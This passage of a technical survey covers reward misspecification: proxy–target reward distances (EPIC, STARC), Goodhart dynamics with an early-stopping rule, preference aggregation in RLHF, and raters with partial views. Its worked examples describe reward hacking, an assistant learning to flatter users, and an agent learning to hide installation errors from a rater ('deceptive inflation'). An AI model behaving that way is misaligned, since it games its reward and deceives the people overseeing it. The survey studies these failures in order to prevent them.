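3. Otherwise, let $u$ and $\tilde u$ be the projections scaled to length 1, and let $\theta$ be the angle between them. Take the step $d = c\,(\tilde u - u)$ for a small $c > 0$. Then
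$$\tilde u\cdot d = c\,(1-\cos\theta), \qquad u\cdot d = -c\,(1-\cos\theta).$$
4. If $\theta > 0$, this step raises the proxy and lowers the target, and for small enough $c$ it stays inside the ball. An unhackable pair must therefore have $\theta = 0$. The two projections then point the same way, so the two values rise and fall together across the whole polytope.

The set of all memoryless policies contains an open set, namely the policies that give every action a positive probability. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help. In the example, moving from probabilities (0.95, 0, 0.05) to (0, 0.96, 0.04) raises the proxy from 0.95 to 0.96 and lowers the target from 0.95 to 0.864. Both policies are within 0.05 of the proxy's optimum, and each takes one action at least 95% of the time.

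Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove that, for finite sets of policies, any target has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. Their proof gradually rotates the target reward toward one that reverses some comparison between policies. Two policies must tie just before the first reversal, and the reward at that point is the proxy. In the example, raising the second action's reward from 0.9 toward 1.1 produces a tie at exactly 1. They assume only that at least two policies have different occupancy measures, but two are not enough. If the target prefers one of the two, a non-constant proxy either shares that preference and is equivalent to the target, or reverses it and is hackable. The argument works when at least three of the occupancy measures don't lie on one line.

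Even then, there may be little room to simplify. In an environment with two states and two actions, they examined every ordering of the four deterministic policies that some reward can produce. In each ordering, the designer could make exactly one pair of policies tie while keeping the rest of the order. Making three policies tie always made the reward constant.

A proxy is hackable, though, if even one bad change exists, however small the loss and however unlikely an optimizer is to make the change. For the first change in the table, the loss is 0.014 per step. The definition also counts harmless cases, such as a dishwashing robot whose policy set includes a policy that neglects the dishes and solves climate change. To decide whether a proxy is good enough, a designer needs to know how large the loss could be.

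### A bound from the largest error

If the proxy is within $\varepsilon$ of the target on every transition, the basic bound limits the regret of the proxy's optimal policy to $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, because each policy's two values differ by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The same limit applies to the loss from switching from any policy to another whose proxy value is at least as high. No better bound is possible from $\varepsilon$ alone. If two actions have target rewards of 1 and $1-2\varepsilon$ and the proxy gives both $1-\varepsilon$, the agent may always choose the second action and lose exactly $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

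The bound requires the error to be small on every transition, including those missing from the data. A reward model usually meets only a much weaker condition, a small average error on its training data. The bound can also be far too pessimistic. Shaping a reward with a potential of 100 in some states changes individual rewards by about 100 without changing any comparison between policies. And the size of the error alone doesn't show whether the proxy is good. Rewards of 0.001 and 0 for two actions are within 0.001 of rewards of 0 and 0.001, yet the two reward functions rank all policies in opposite orders.

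### Distances that ignore harmless differences

A better measure would first remove the differences that don't matter. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed one called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first replaces each reward $R$ with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

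where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are independent random states and actions from distributions the user chooses. If shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward, the first term in the brackets cancels $\gamma\Phi(s')$, the second cancels $-\Phi(s)$, and the third removes the constant left over. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions, and the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. It is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and 1 for exact opposites.

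For finite environments, Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret of the proxy's optimal policy is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\;D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\tilde R),$$

where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the size of the target reward. The constant $K$ must be large enough that neither optimal policy, at any time step, makes a transition more than $K$ times as likely as the chosen distribution does. Computing the distance doesn't require the transition probabilities, so the bound also applies to environments nobody has tested. But it is loose. With 10 states, 4 actions and a uniform distribution over transitions, $K$ can be 400. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lVert R\rVert_2 = 1$, a distance of 0.01 gives a bound of 640, which is more than any policy could lose.

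Skalse, Motwani and colleagues extend this bound to any change of policy that doesn't lower the proxy. A deeper problem they identify is that $\lVert R\rVert_2$ can be very large even when all policies have nearly the same value. Suppose every action leads to state $x$ or $y$ with equal probability, and both rewards give 100 for reaching $x$ and −100 for reaching $y$. The target adds 1 for action $a$, and the proxy adds 1 for action $b$. The large rewards average out, so the proxy's best policy is the target's worst. But because EPIC removes shaping and not next-state redistribution, the large rewards still dominate the correlation, and the EPIC distance is only 0.005.

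STARC (standardized reward comparison) distances remove both. One version works as follows:

1. Fix any policy, such as choosing actions uniformly at random, and let $V(s)$ be its value from state $s$ under the reward $R$.
2. Replace the reward with $c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V(S') - V(s)\big]$, where $S'$ now follows the environment's real transition probabilities.
3. Divide the result by its norm, so that scale doesn't matter, and measure the distance between the two standardized rewards.

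In the example, the expectation removes the rewards of 100 and −100, leaving 0.5 for $a$ and −0.5 for $b$ under the target, and the reverse under the proxy. After step 3 the two rewards are exact opposites, as they should be.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that for every STARC distance $d$ there is a constant $U$ such that, whenever $\tilde J(\pi') \ge \tilde J(\pi)$,

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi') \;\le\; U\,\big(\max J-\min J\big)\,d(R,\tilde R).$$

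Here $J$ is target value and $\tilde J$ is proxy value, so the loss is now relative to the range of target values that policies can achieve. A lower bound of the same form also holds. For some smaller constant $L > 0$ and every pair of rewards, there is a change of policy that doesn't lower the proxy value but lowers the target value by at least $L\,(\max J - \min J)\,d(R,\tilde R)$. A small distance is therefore necessary as well as sufficient for a small worst-case loss, and any other distance with both bounds agrees with STARC up to constant factors. The theorem doesn't give the size of $U$, which depends on the environment.

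| Distance | Needs the dynamics | Upper bound on loss | Lower bound on worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | No | Yes, relative to the size of the reward | No |
| DARD | Yes | None proved | No |
| STARC | Yes | Yes, relative to the range of policy values | Yes |

In 2022, Blake Wulfe and colleagues proposed DARD, which adapts EPIC to known dynamics. The DARD distance between two rewards can still be positive when they differ only on impossible transitions. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance that ignores the dynamics can give a positive lower bound on regret in every environment, because regret is always 0 in an environment where actions have no effect.

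Skalse, Motwani and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards generated in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation between distance and the regret of optimal policies was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance with the same norms. In larger environments, users have to estimate the distances from samples. On a simulated robot arm, the estimated STARC distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was about 0.9, although the true distance is 0. The estimates still ranked five hand-written rewards correctly, so they may be useful for comparing proxies, but they can't be used in the regret bound.

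A reward distance estimated from samples can also miss errors in states the samples rarely reach. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage for a maze task. It matches the true reward except near one distant spot behind a wall, where it gives more reward than the goal does. On transitions from random exploration, Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017, compared with 0.036 for a learned reward. Yet agents trained on Mirage had an average true return of −30.4, compared with −5.5 for those trained on the learned reward and −5.2 for those trained on the true reward. When the transitions came from a mixture of random and expert behavior, which visited the spot more often, Mirage's distance rose to 0.397.

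### Agreement with a person's rankings

All of these distances need the true reward for comparison, which a designer usually doesn't have. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, instead ask a person to rank some trajectories, or gambles between trajectories, and check how well the proxy reproduces the ranking. If $P$ pairs have the same order in both rankings and $Q$ have opposite orders, their trajectory alignment coefficient is

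$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}},$$

where $X$ counts the pairs tied only under the proxy and $Y$ those tied only in the person's ranking. It ranges from −1 to 1.

In one driving example, a proxy gives a return of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 4, so it scores higher than staying parked under the proxy, but a person would prefer to stay parked. The proxy's ranking matches the person's in the other five of the six comparisons, so $\sigma = (5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$.

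Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for a small grid game. Participants picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficients. The "expert" ranking of 12 trajectories came from the game's own performance measure, so the study didn't test how well the method works with inconsistent human judgments.

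Shaping doesn't affect the coefficient as long as the trajectories in each comparison have the same distribution of starting states. But the coefficient doesn't bound regret, because it counts reversed comparisons without weighting them by the reward at stake. Optimizing the proxy can lose a lot of target reward even when the score is perfect. Suppose three actions have target rewards of 1, 0.1 and 0 and proxy rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0. Both rewards rank the actions identically, so $\sigma = 1$. Yet moving from probabilities (0.5, 0, 0.5) to (0, 0.6, 0.4) raises the proxy from 0.5 to 0.54 and cuts the target from 0.5 to 0.06. The coefficient would detect this only if the person also ranked such mixtures.

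### Why the target value turns down

Worst-case bounds allow for any change of policy, but training usually moves through many small improvements. Karwowski and colleagues study how Goodhart's law applies during training. The law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In reinforcement learning, target value typically rises at first and later falls while the proxy keeps improving.

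They measure the difference between two rewards by the angle $\theta$ between the projections $v$ and $\tilde v$ from the proof above. This angle is equivalent to a STARC distance up to constant factors. They model training as steepest ascent, which always moves the occupancy measure in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

Suppose an assistant alternates between two kinds of step, checking its work with probability $p$ in one and flattering the user with probability $q$ in the other. Its policies form a square. The target value is $2p - q$ and the proxy value is $2p + q$, so the angle between them is about 53°. Training starts at $p = q = 0.5$.

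| Point on the path | Proxy value | Target value |
|---|---|---|
| Start: $p = 0.5,\ q = 0.5$ | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Edge of the square: $p = 1,\ q = 0.75$ | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| End: $p = 1,\ q = 1$ | 3 | 1 |

At first the path runs straight along the proxy's direction. Because the angle is less than 90°, this also raises the target value. At $p = 1$ the path hits the edge of the square. The assistant can't check its work any more often, so it can raise the proxy only by flattering more, which lowers the target value.

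In general, the path changes direction each time it reaches a new face of the polytope, and each turn may lead in a direction that lowers the target value. Each turn also reduces the proxy's gain per unit of distance, so the angle between the path and the proxy reward grows. Longer training is therefore riskier, and a smaller angle between the proxy and target rewards makes a fall in the target value less likely.

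### Stopping before the downturn

If the designer knows that the angle is at most some $\theta \le 90°$, there is a point up to which training is provably safe. A step that makes an angle $\phi$ with the proxy's direction raises the proxy by $\lVert\tilde v\rVert\cos\phi$ per unit of distance. The target may lie up to $\theta$ further away from the step, and the step lowers some possible target if $\phi + \theta > 90°$, which is the same as $\cos\phi < \sin\theta$. The rule in Karwowski and colleagues is therefore to stop before the first step for which

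$$\frac{\tilde J(\pi_{i+1}) - \tilde J(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta^{\pi_{i+1}} - \eta^{\pi_i}\rVert} \;<\; \sin\theta\;\lVert\tilde v\rVert.$$

The paper's pseudocode has this inequality backwards. For the assistant, $\lVert\tilde v\rVert = \sqrt5$ and $\sin\theta = 0.8$, so the threshold is about 1.79. The first stretch of the path gains $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$ per unit of distance, which is above the threshold. The second gains only 1, so training stops at the edge of the square, where the target value is 1.25.

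No step before the stopping point lowers any target within angle $\theta$ of the proxy. If the gain per unit of distance only falls during training, as it does in steepest ascent, the rule also stops at the point on the path with the best worst-case target value. With other optimizers, training may stop sooner than necessary. If the true angle is larger than $\theta$, the guarantee fails. The designer could estimate the angle from a limited number of expert judgments, but the theorem takes it as given.

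Stopping early can also miss an improvement. If the target were instead $0.4p + 2.2q$, which makes the same angle with the proxy but on the other side, continuing to the end would have raised the target value from 2.05 to 2.6. The designer can't tell which target is the intended one from the proxy and the angle alone, so stopping early to avoid the loss in the other case means missing this gain.

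Karwowski and colleagues tested these ideas on grids, trees and random environments with up to 512 states. They sampled pairs of random rewards, took one as the target, and used mixtures of the two as proxies. The target value fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments. That figure depends on how they sampled proxies and includes drops of any size, so it isn't an estimate for practical systems. Given the correct angle, the stopping rule prevented the drop every time, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment's type and size. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the target.

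They also show how to find the policy with the best worst case among all policies, not only those on one training path. The designer maximizes the proxy value minus a penalty on the part of the occupancy measure perpendicular to $\tilde v$, weighted in proportion to $\tan\theta$. Both methods require occupancy measures, which are hard to estimate in large environments.

### Is reward hacking inevitable?

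Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that no training method can avoid the problem. They borrow a model from economics, in which employees shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. An output has $N$ dimensions of quality, such as accuracy and clarity, and the evaluation covers only $K < N$ of them. The agent divides a fixed budget of effort $e_1 + \dots + e_N \le B$ among the dimensions. Effort $e_i$ produces quality $g_i(e_i)$ with diminishing returns, and the designer wants to maximize $\sum_i w_i\,g_i(e_i)$. The agent instead acts as if the weights were

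$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases}\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers dimension } i,\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it does not,}\end{cases}$$

where $r_i > 0$ is the reward for dimension $i$ and $\lambda$ is the share of its behavior that the evaluation drives.

They conclude that the agent puts too little effort into the uncovered dimensions and that the designer ends up worse off. With two equally valuable dimensions, $g_i(e) = \sqrt e$ and a budget of 1, splitting effort equally is best and gives a total value of 1.41. If the evaluation covers only the first dimension, with $r_1 = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the agent's weights are 1 and 0.5. It spends 0.8 of its effort on the first dimension and 0.2 on the second, which lowers the total to 1.34. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, the total falls toward 1.

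The finiteness of the evaluation is not enough to support this argument. A score that equals the designer's objective is a single number, so $K = 1$, yet maximizing it causes no distortion. One such score is the reward of 1 for a run that satisfies a finite-horizon formula. In reply to a similar objection, Wang and Huang say that a single score compresses all the dimensions into one and so leaves most of them uncontrolled. But the designer's objective compresses them in the same way. Distortion depends on whether the score gives each dimension the right weight, and the formula for $\tilde w_i$ simply assumes that the evaluation gives some valued dimensions no weight.

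The result also requires that the dimensions compete for one budget and that effort on one does not fully carry over to the others. If careful reasoning improved accuracy and clarity equally, rewarding accuracy alone would be enough. Wang and Huang acknowledge that such links weaken the distortion. The first bit of effort on each dimension must also be valuable enough that neither the designer nor the agent would neglect any of them completely. Wang and Huang say that their conclusion holds without this condition, but there are counterexamples. With $g_i(e) = \ln(1+e)$, weights of 3 and 1 and a budget of 1, the best plan puts all effort into the first dimension. An agent rewarded only for that dimension does the same, so nothing is lost.

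They propose computing $\tilde w_i/w_i$ for each dimension before deployment and expecting too little effort on any covered dimension whose ratio is below 1. But effort depends on how the ratios compare with each other, so a ratio below 1 doesn't always mean too little effort. If $r_1$ is 0.9 in the square-root example, the first dimension has a ratio of 0.95, but its share of effort rises from 0.5 to 0.78.

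In a further proposition about agents that use tools, Wang and Huang assume that each tool and some fixed fraction of the pairs of tools add a dimension of quality, so the number of dimensions grows with the square of the number of tools. If every pair counts, 10 tools give 55 dimensions and 100 tools give 5,050. An evaluation that covers five dimensions per tool then covers 91% of the dimensions with 10 tools and 10% with 100. They infer that the distortion must eventually exceed that of any system with fixed coverage, but their earlier results don't prove that distortion grows as coverage falls. The loss depends on how much the uncovered dimensions matter, and thousands of rare interactions between tools may together matter less to the designer than a single common interaction.

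## What preference comparisons reveal about the intended goal

The regret bounds in the previous section need a true reward to compare the proxy with. When nobody can write that reward down, developers usually estimate it from people's choices. A rater sees a prompt $x$ and two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each answer has a reward $r(x,y)$ and that the rater picks $y_1$ with probability

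$$\Pr(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The rater picks the better answer 73% of the time when the rewards differ by 1, and 95% of the time when they differ by 3.

To fit a reward model $r_\phi$, usually a neural network, developers choose the parameters $\phi$ that make the observed choices most likely. Write $y^w$ for the answer that the rater chose in each comparison and $y^l$ for the other. The likelihood of $n$ independent choices is

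$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} \sigma\big(r_\phi(x_i,y_i^w) - r_\phi(x_i,y_i^l)\big),$$

and training minimizes the negative logarithm of this product. For example, if raters choose one answer over another 75 times out of 100, the best fit puts their rewards $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ apart. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the fitted reward as the proxy. Even with unlimited data and a network that can represent any function, the choices may not determine the target.

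### A constant for each prompt

The likelihood depends only on differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. Adding any number $c(x)$ to the reward of every answer to prompt $x$ therefore leaves the likelihood unchanged, so no amount of data can determine $c(x)$. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey from 2026, notes that developers either fix the constant by convention or use the scores only for comparisons.

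The constant doesn't affect which answer to a prompt scores highest. It also doesn't affect how policies rank over many prompts, because policies don't choose their prompts, so every policy's value shifts by the same $\mathbb{E}[c(x)]$. Adding the constant is potential shaping in which each prompt has its own potential.

The constant matters if developers compare scores across prompts, for instance by discarding every answer that scores below 2. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that if raters compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data gives no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's. The constant can also matter in a conversation where each turn gets its own score. The model's answer influences the next prompt, so the model could score higher by steering users toward prompts with large constants.

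### Comparisons of whole trajectories

Skalse and colleagues work out what comparisons between multi-step runs reveal about the intended goal. In their noisy model, the rater prefers one run to another with probability $\sigma(\beta\,\Delta G)$, where $\Delta G$ is the difference in discounted return and $\beta$ is a known constant. The rater chooses more consistently when $\beta$ is larger.

| Unlimited data on | What remains undetermined |
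|---|---|
| Noisy choices between fragments of any length | Rewards for impossible transitions |
| Noisy choices between whole runs | Shaping with equal potentials at all starting states; rewards for unreachable transitions |
| Noiseless choices between whole runs | All of the above, positive scaling and possibly more |
| Noiseless choices between lotteries over whole runs | Shaping with equal potentials at all starting states; positive scaling; rewards for unreachable transitions |

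Comparing fragments of runs reveals the most about the reward because a rater can compare a single transition with an empty fragment, whose return is 0. Comparing whole runs reveals the return up to a constant, which is enough to find the optimal policy.

A rater who compares runs also reveals the difference in reward between an action's possible outcomes. Demonstrations don't reveal this difference, because next-state redistribution can move reward between those outcomes without changing the demonstrated behavior. A reward learned from comparisons therefore still works if the transition probabilities change, as long as the discount factor stays the same and no new transitions become reachable.

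Noisy choices are more informative than noiseless ones. Suppose three outcomes are worth 10, 6 and 0 to one rater and 10, 4 and 0 to another. If neither makes mistakes, they give identical answers whenever they compare two of these outcomes. But the first would rather have the middle outcome than a coin toss between the other two, which is worth 5, and the second would rather have the coin toss. An agent whose actions have random outcomes therefore needs to know which rater it serves. If the raters sometimes err, the learner can infer the difference in value between two outcomes from how often a rater chooses the worse one. This works only if the noise has the form the learner assumes. Asking raters to compare lotteries, such as the coin toss, also reveals the relative sizes of these differences.

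### Raters who disagree

These results assume a single set of preferences, but developers usually pool labels from many people. Suppose that 51% of raters value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.9, while 49% value A at 0 and B at 1. If nobody makes mistakes, A wins 51% of comparisons. The fitted model scores A higher by $\ln(0.51/0.49) \approx 0.04$, so a policy that maximizes the fitted reward always gives A. The mean utility of A is 0.51, and that of B is

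$$0.51 \times 0.9 + 0.49 \times 1 = 0.949.$$

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that no deterministic method can always recover the order of mean utilities from such comparisons. If 51% of people valued A at 1 and B at 0, and 49% valued A at 0.9 and B at 1, the labels would be the same, but A would now have the higher mean, 0.951 against 0.49.

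They call anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model "hidden context". The rater's identity is one example, and the instructions the rater followed are another. Their main theorem shows how the fitted model combines different contexts. Let $p(a,b)$ be the overall probability that a rater prefers $a$ to $b$, with $p(a,a) = \tfrac12$, and suppose that every pair is equally common in the data. At the best-fitting scores $\hat u$, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to each score is zero, which means that

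$$\sum_b \sigma\big(\hat u(a) - \hat u(b)\big) = \sum_b p(a,b) \quad\text{for every } a.$$

The left side is the same increasing function of $\hat u(a)$ for every answer, so the model ranks answers by their average probability of winning against the others. This is the Borda count, a voting rule in which a candidate's score depends on how many rivals each voter ranks below it.

The Borda count follows the majority when there are only two answers, but with more, the ranking of A and B can depend on which other answers are in the data. For example, we can add an answer C that the first group values at 0 and the second at 0.5. The first row below shows each answer's average win rate against the other two.

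| Labels | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 0.51 | 0.745 | 0.245 |
| The first group claims to prefer C to B | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

B now comes first, although A still beats each of the others 51% to 49%. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists it as a known property of the Borda count that it can fail to choose an option that wins every head-to-head contest. Choosing B improves mean utility here, but the second row shows how raters can exploit the rule. If the first group pretends to prefer C to B, A returns to first place, which gains each member of that group 0.1 and loses each member of the other group 1.

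Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the ranking matches mean utility when raters' deviations from the mean are independent across answers and have the same, reasonably well-behaved distribution for each answer. The example doesn't meet these conditions, because opinions about A vary far more than opinions about B. The Borda count depends on where an answer falls in each person's ranking, so it tends to give little weight to very strong preferences. This hurts low-income students if a college-advice chatbot learns mostly from wealthier users who don't want to read about grants, but it can also stop a few people with extreme views from determining the outcome.

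### How far average utility can fall

If raters are noisy, even pooled labels contain some information about preference strength. Suppose each rater in the original two-answer example follows a Bradley-Terry model with $\beta = 4.6$. The first group then picks A only 61% of the time, because it barely prefers A, while the second picks A 1% of the time. A wins 32% of all comparisons, so the fitted model correctly ranks B first. The ranking is wrong only if $\beta$ exceeds about 39, where the raters' choices are nearly noiseless.

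Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much can still go wrong. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each rater follows a Bradley-Terry model with the same $\beta$. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over populations and with unlimited data. If each rater makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

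$$D = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

If raters pick the worst possible answer over the best 1% of the time, $\beta$ is about 4.6 and $D$ is about 2.34.

The loss occurs because choice probabilities level off as preferences get stronger. At $\beta = 4.6$, a preference of 1 raises the probability of choosing an answer from 0.5 to 0.99, while a preference of 0.01 raises it by about 0.0115. A hundred of these weak preferences have the same total strength as the strong one, but their effects add up to 1.15, which is 2.34 times as large. If 2.3% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, and everyone else values the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.01, then every comparison splits 50–50. The special answer has 2.34 times the average utility of any other, but it can't be identified from the labels.

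| Method | Distortion with no limit on the policy | Distortion if the policy must stay close to the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At most $D^2$; at least about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large | Can grow exponentially with $\beta$ |
| Nash learning from human feedback | $D$ | $D$ |

Nash learning doesn't fit a reward. It looks for a distribution of answers that wins at least half the time, on average, against every other permitted distribution. To see why this achieves $D$, let $U$ be the average utility of its policy and $U^*$ that of the best permitted policy. Gölz and colleagues bound the curve $\sigma$ between straight lines and show that the first policy's win rate against the second is at most

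$$\tfrac12 + \beta\Big(\tfrac14\,U - \ell\, U^*\Big), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12}{\beta}.$$

Because the win rate is at least $\tfrac12$, $U^*/U$ is at most $1/(4\ell)$, which equals $D$.

RLHF can do much worse when the policy must stay close to the reference policy, the model from which fine-tuning starts. Take three answers and $\beta = 10$. Most people value $a$ at 0.1, $b$ at 0 and $c$ at 1, while one person in a thousand values $b$ at 1 and the others at 0. If almost every comparison is against $c$, then $a$ wins about 0.06% of its comparisons and $b$ about 0.10%, because the one person in a thousand almost always prefers $b$ to $c$. The fitted model scores $b$ above $a$, although $a$ has about 100 times the average utility. This does no harm if the policy can choose $c$. But if the reference policy almost never produces $c$, a policy that must stay close to it can effectively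 choose only between $a$ and $b$, and RLHF trains it to choose $b$. If the two answers in each comparison aren't drawn independently, the distortion has no upper limit.

### What better data could fix

The lower bound for all methods assumes one comparison per rater. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies what happens if the same person compares the same pair $d$ times. The obvious approach estimates each person's utility gap, restricts it to the possible range and averages over people. This is biased because when the true gap is 1, the largest possible, the estimate can be too low but never too high. Because of this bias, ranking models whose average utilities differ by $\Delta$ can require $d$ on the order of $1/\Delta^2$.

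Aiyer and Shao remove most of the bias by writing the gap as a series. If a person chooses one option with probability $p$, the gap is

$$\frac1\beta\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac1\beta\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

The estimate from $W$ wins in $d$ comparisons is $(H_W - H_{d-W})/\beta$, where $H_k = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1k$ and $H_0 = 0$. Its expected value is exactly the sum of the first $d$ terms of the series, and the remaining terms shrink exponentially with $d$. The number of repetitions needed therefore grows only like $\log(1/\Delta)$, and provably no method can improve on this rate.

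The method requires a known $\beta$ and independent answers each time a comparison is repeated. Asking again adds no information if the person remembers the first answer and repeats it, or never makes mistakes. Repetition is also rare in practice. One dataset from LM Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

Developers who know something about their users can give different answers to different people. In the original example, giving A to the first group and B to the second yields an average utility of 1, better than any single answer. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, learn such a policy from one comparison per user. The policy achieves the bound $D$ within every group at once, relative to the best single distribution of answers for that group,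 even if the groups overlap. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favorite answer, and the policy is allowed to give it, the distortion for that group approaches 1. In a test that simulated comparisons from people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The method requires each user's group memberships during both training and use.

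Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy is a reward model that predicts a distribution of utilities for each answer and doesn't require a record of the hidden context. A wide distribution indicates disagreement. They tested the model on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. Scoring each answer by the 1st percentile of its predicted distribution reduced this to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

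This helps a cautious designer but doesn't recover mean utility. The method assumes that the utilities of the two answers vary independently, but in the 51% example, the people who like A less are the ones who like B more. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices can't identify how preferences are distributed among differing raters, and that identifying this distribution requires rankings of at least three answers.

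### Raters who see only part of what happened

Even a single rater with consistent preferences can mislead the learner by misjudging what the agent did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a rater who sees observations, such as a log file, instead of the full run. The rater forms a belief about what happened and compares runs by their expected return under that belief. If the learner ignores the rater's limited view and each run always produces the same observations, standard RLHF learns the apparent return $G_{\text{obs}}$ and favors the policy with the highest average apparent return, $J_{\text{obs}}$.

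For example, suppose an agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The drivers alone are worth 1. A successful CUDA installation brings the total to 11, a logged failure brings it to −4, and a hidden failure brings it to −5. The CUDA installation succeeds half the time. When the log mentions only the drivers, the rater thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there or hid a failure, so the rater values this log at −2, the average of 1 and −5.

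| Plan | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and log any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

The agent learns to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the agent looks better than the best policy and the rater overestimates its runs by more than the best policy's. A more suspicious rater prevents this here, because hiding errors no longer benefits the agent once the rater assigns a probability above $5/6$ to a hidden failure.

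But suspicion can lead the agent to attempt an installation it should skip. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers. If the rater is 90% sure that a log without CUDA conceals a failure, stopping appears to be worth −4.4. Trying openly is worth −2.5, so the agent tries to install CUDA to show that it isn't hiding a failure. This is called overjustification, where the agent gives up true value and the rater underestimates its runs by less.

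Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these two failures must occur whenever the policy that looks best isn't truly optimal and the truly optimal policy doesn't look best. Let $E^+(\pi)$ be the average amount by which the rater overestimates runs, counting underestimates as 0, and let $E^-(\pi)$ be the same for underestimates. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi).$$

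The learned policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than the optimal one but a lower $J$. It must therefore have a higher $E^+$, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower $E^-$, which is overjustification.

### When the true return is still identifiable

A learner that knows the rater's beliefs can try to correct for them. Represent the beliefs as a matrix $\mathbf B$ that turns the returns of all runs into the expected return for each possible observation. The rater's choices then determine $\mathbf B G$ up to a constant, where $G$ is the true return. A change $G'$ in the returns does not affect the choices if $\mathbf B G' = 0$, meaning that it averages to zero under the rater's belief for every observation. Such a change matters only if some reward on states could produce it. Lang and colleagues prove that the choices determine the return up to a constant exactly when zero is the only change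 that meets both conditions.

The CUDA example allows such changes because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was prepared to hide errors. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely, the rater's choices reveal only their average reward. A reward of 10 in both cases fits the data, but so do rewards of 30 for success with error hiding and −10 for success without it. An agent that maximizes the second pair of rewards will hide errors even though the learner modeled the rater perfectly.

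In another example the ambiguity disappears. An agent installs the programming language Python and may then try to add NumPy, a package for it. A log that mentions only Python could mean that the agent stopped or that it installed NumPy quietly. All other logs have only one explanation, and the return is a sum of rewards for the states visited. The learner can therefore work out the value of stopping from three other runs:

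$$\underbrace{G(\text{Python, then NumPy fails})}_{0} - \underbrace{G(\text{NumPy fails at once})}_{-1} + \underbrace{G(\text{do nothing})}_{0} = 1.$$

If the ambiguous log appears to be worth 3.5 and the rater considers both explanations equally likely, the quiet installation must be worth 6.

When the data leave no ambiguity about the return, a small enough error in the beliefs we assume the raters hold causes at most a proportional error in the inferred return, though the multiplier can be large. In four tests with simulated raters, modeling their beliefs correctly led to the optimal policy three times, while standard RLHF never found it. One of those three successes was luck, because the data in that test left the return ambiguous.

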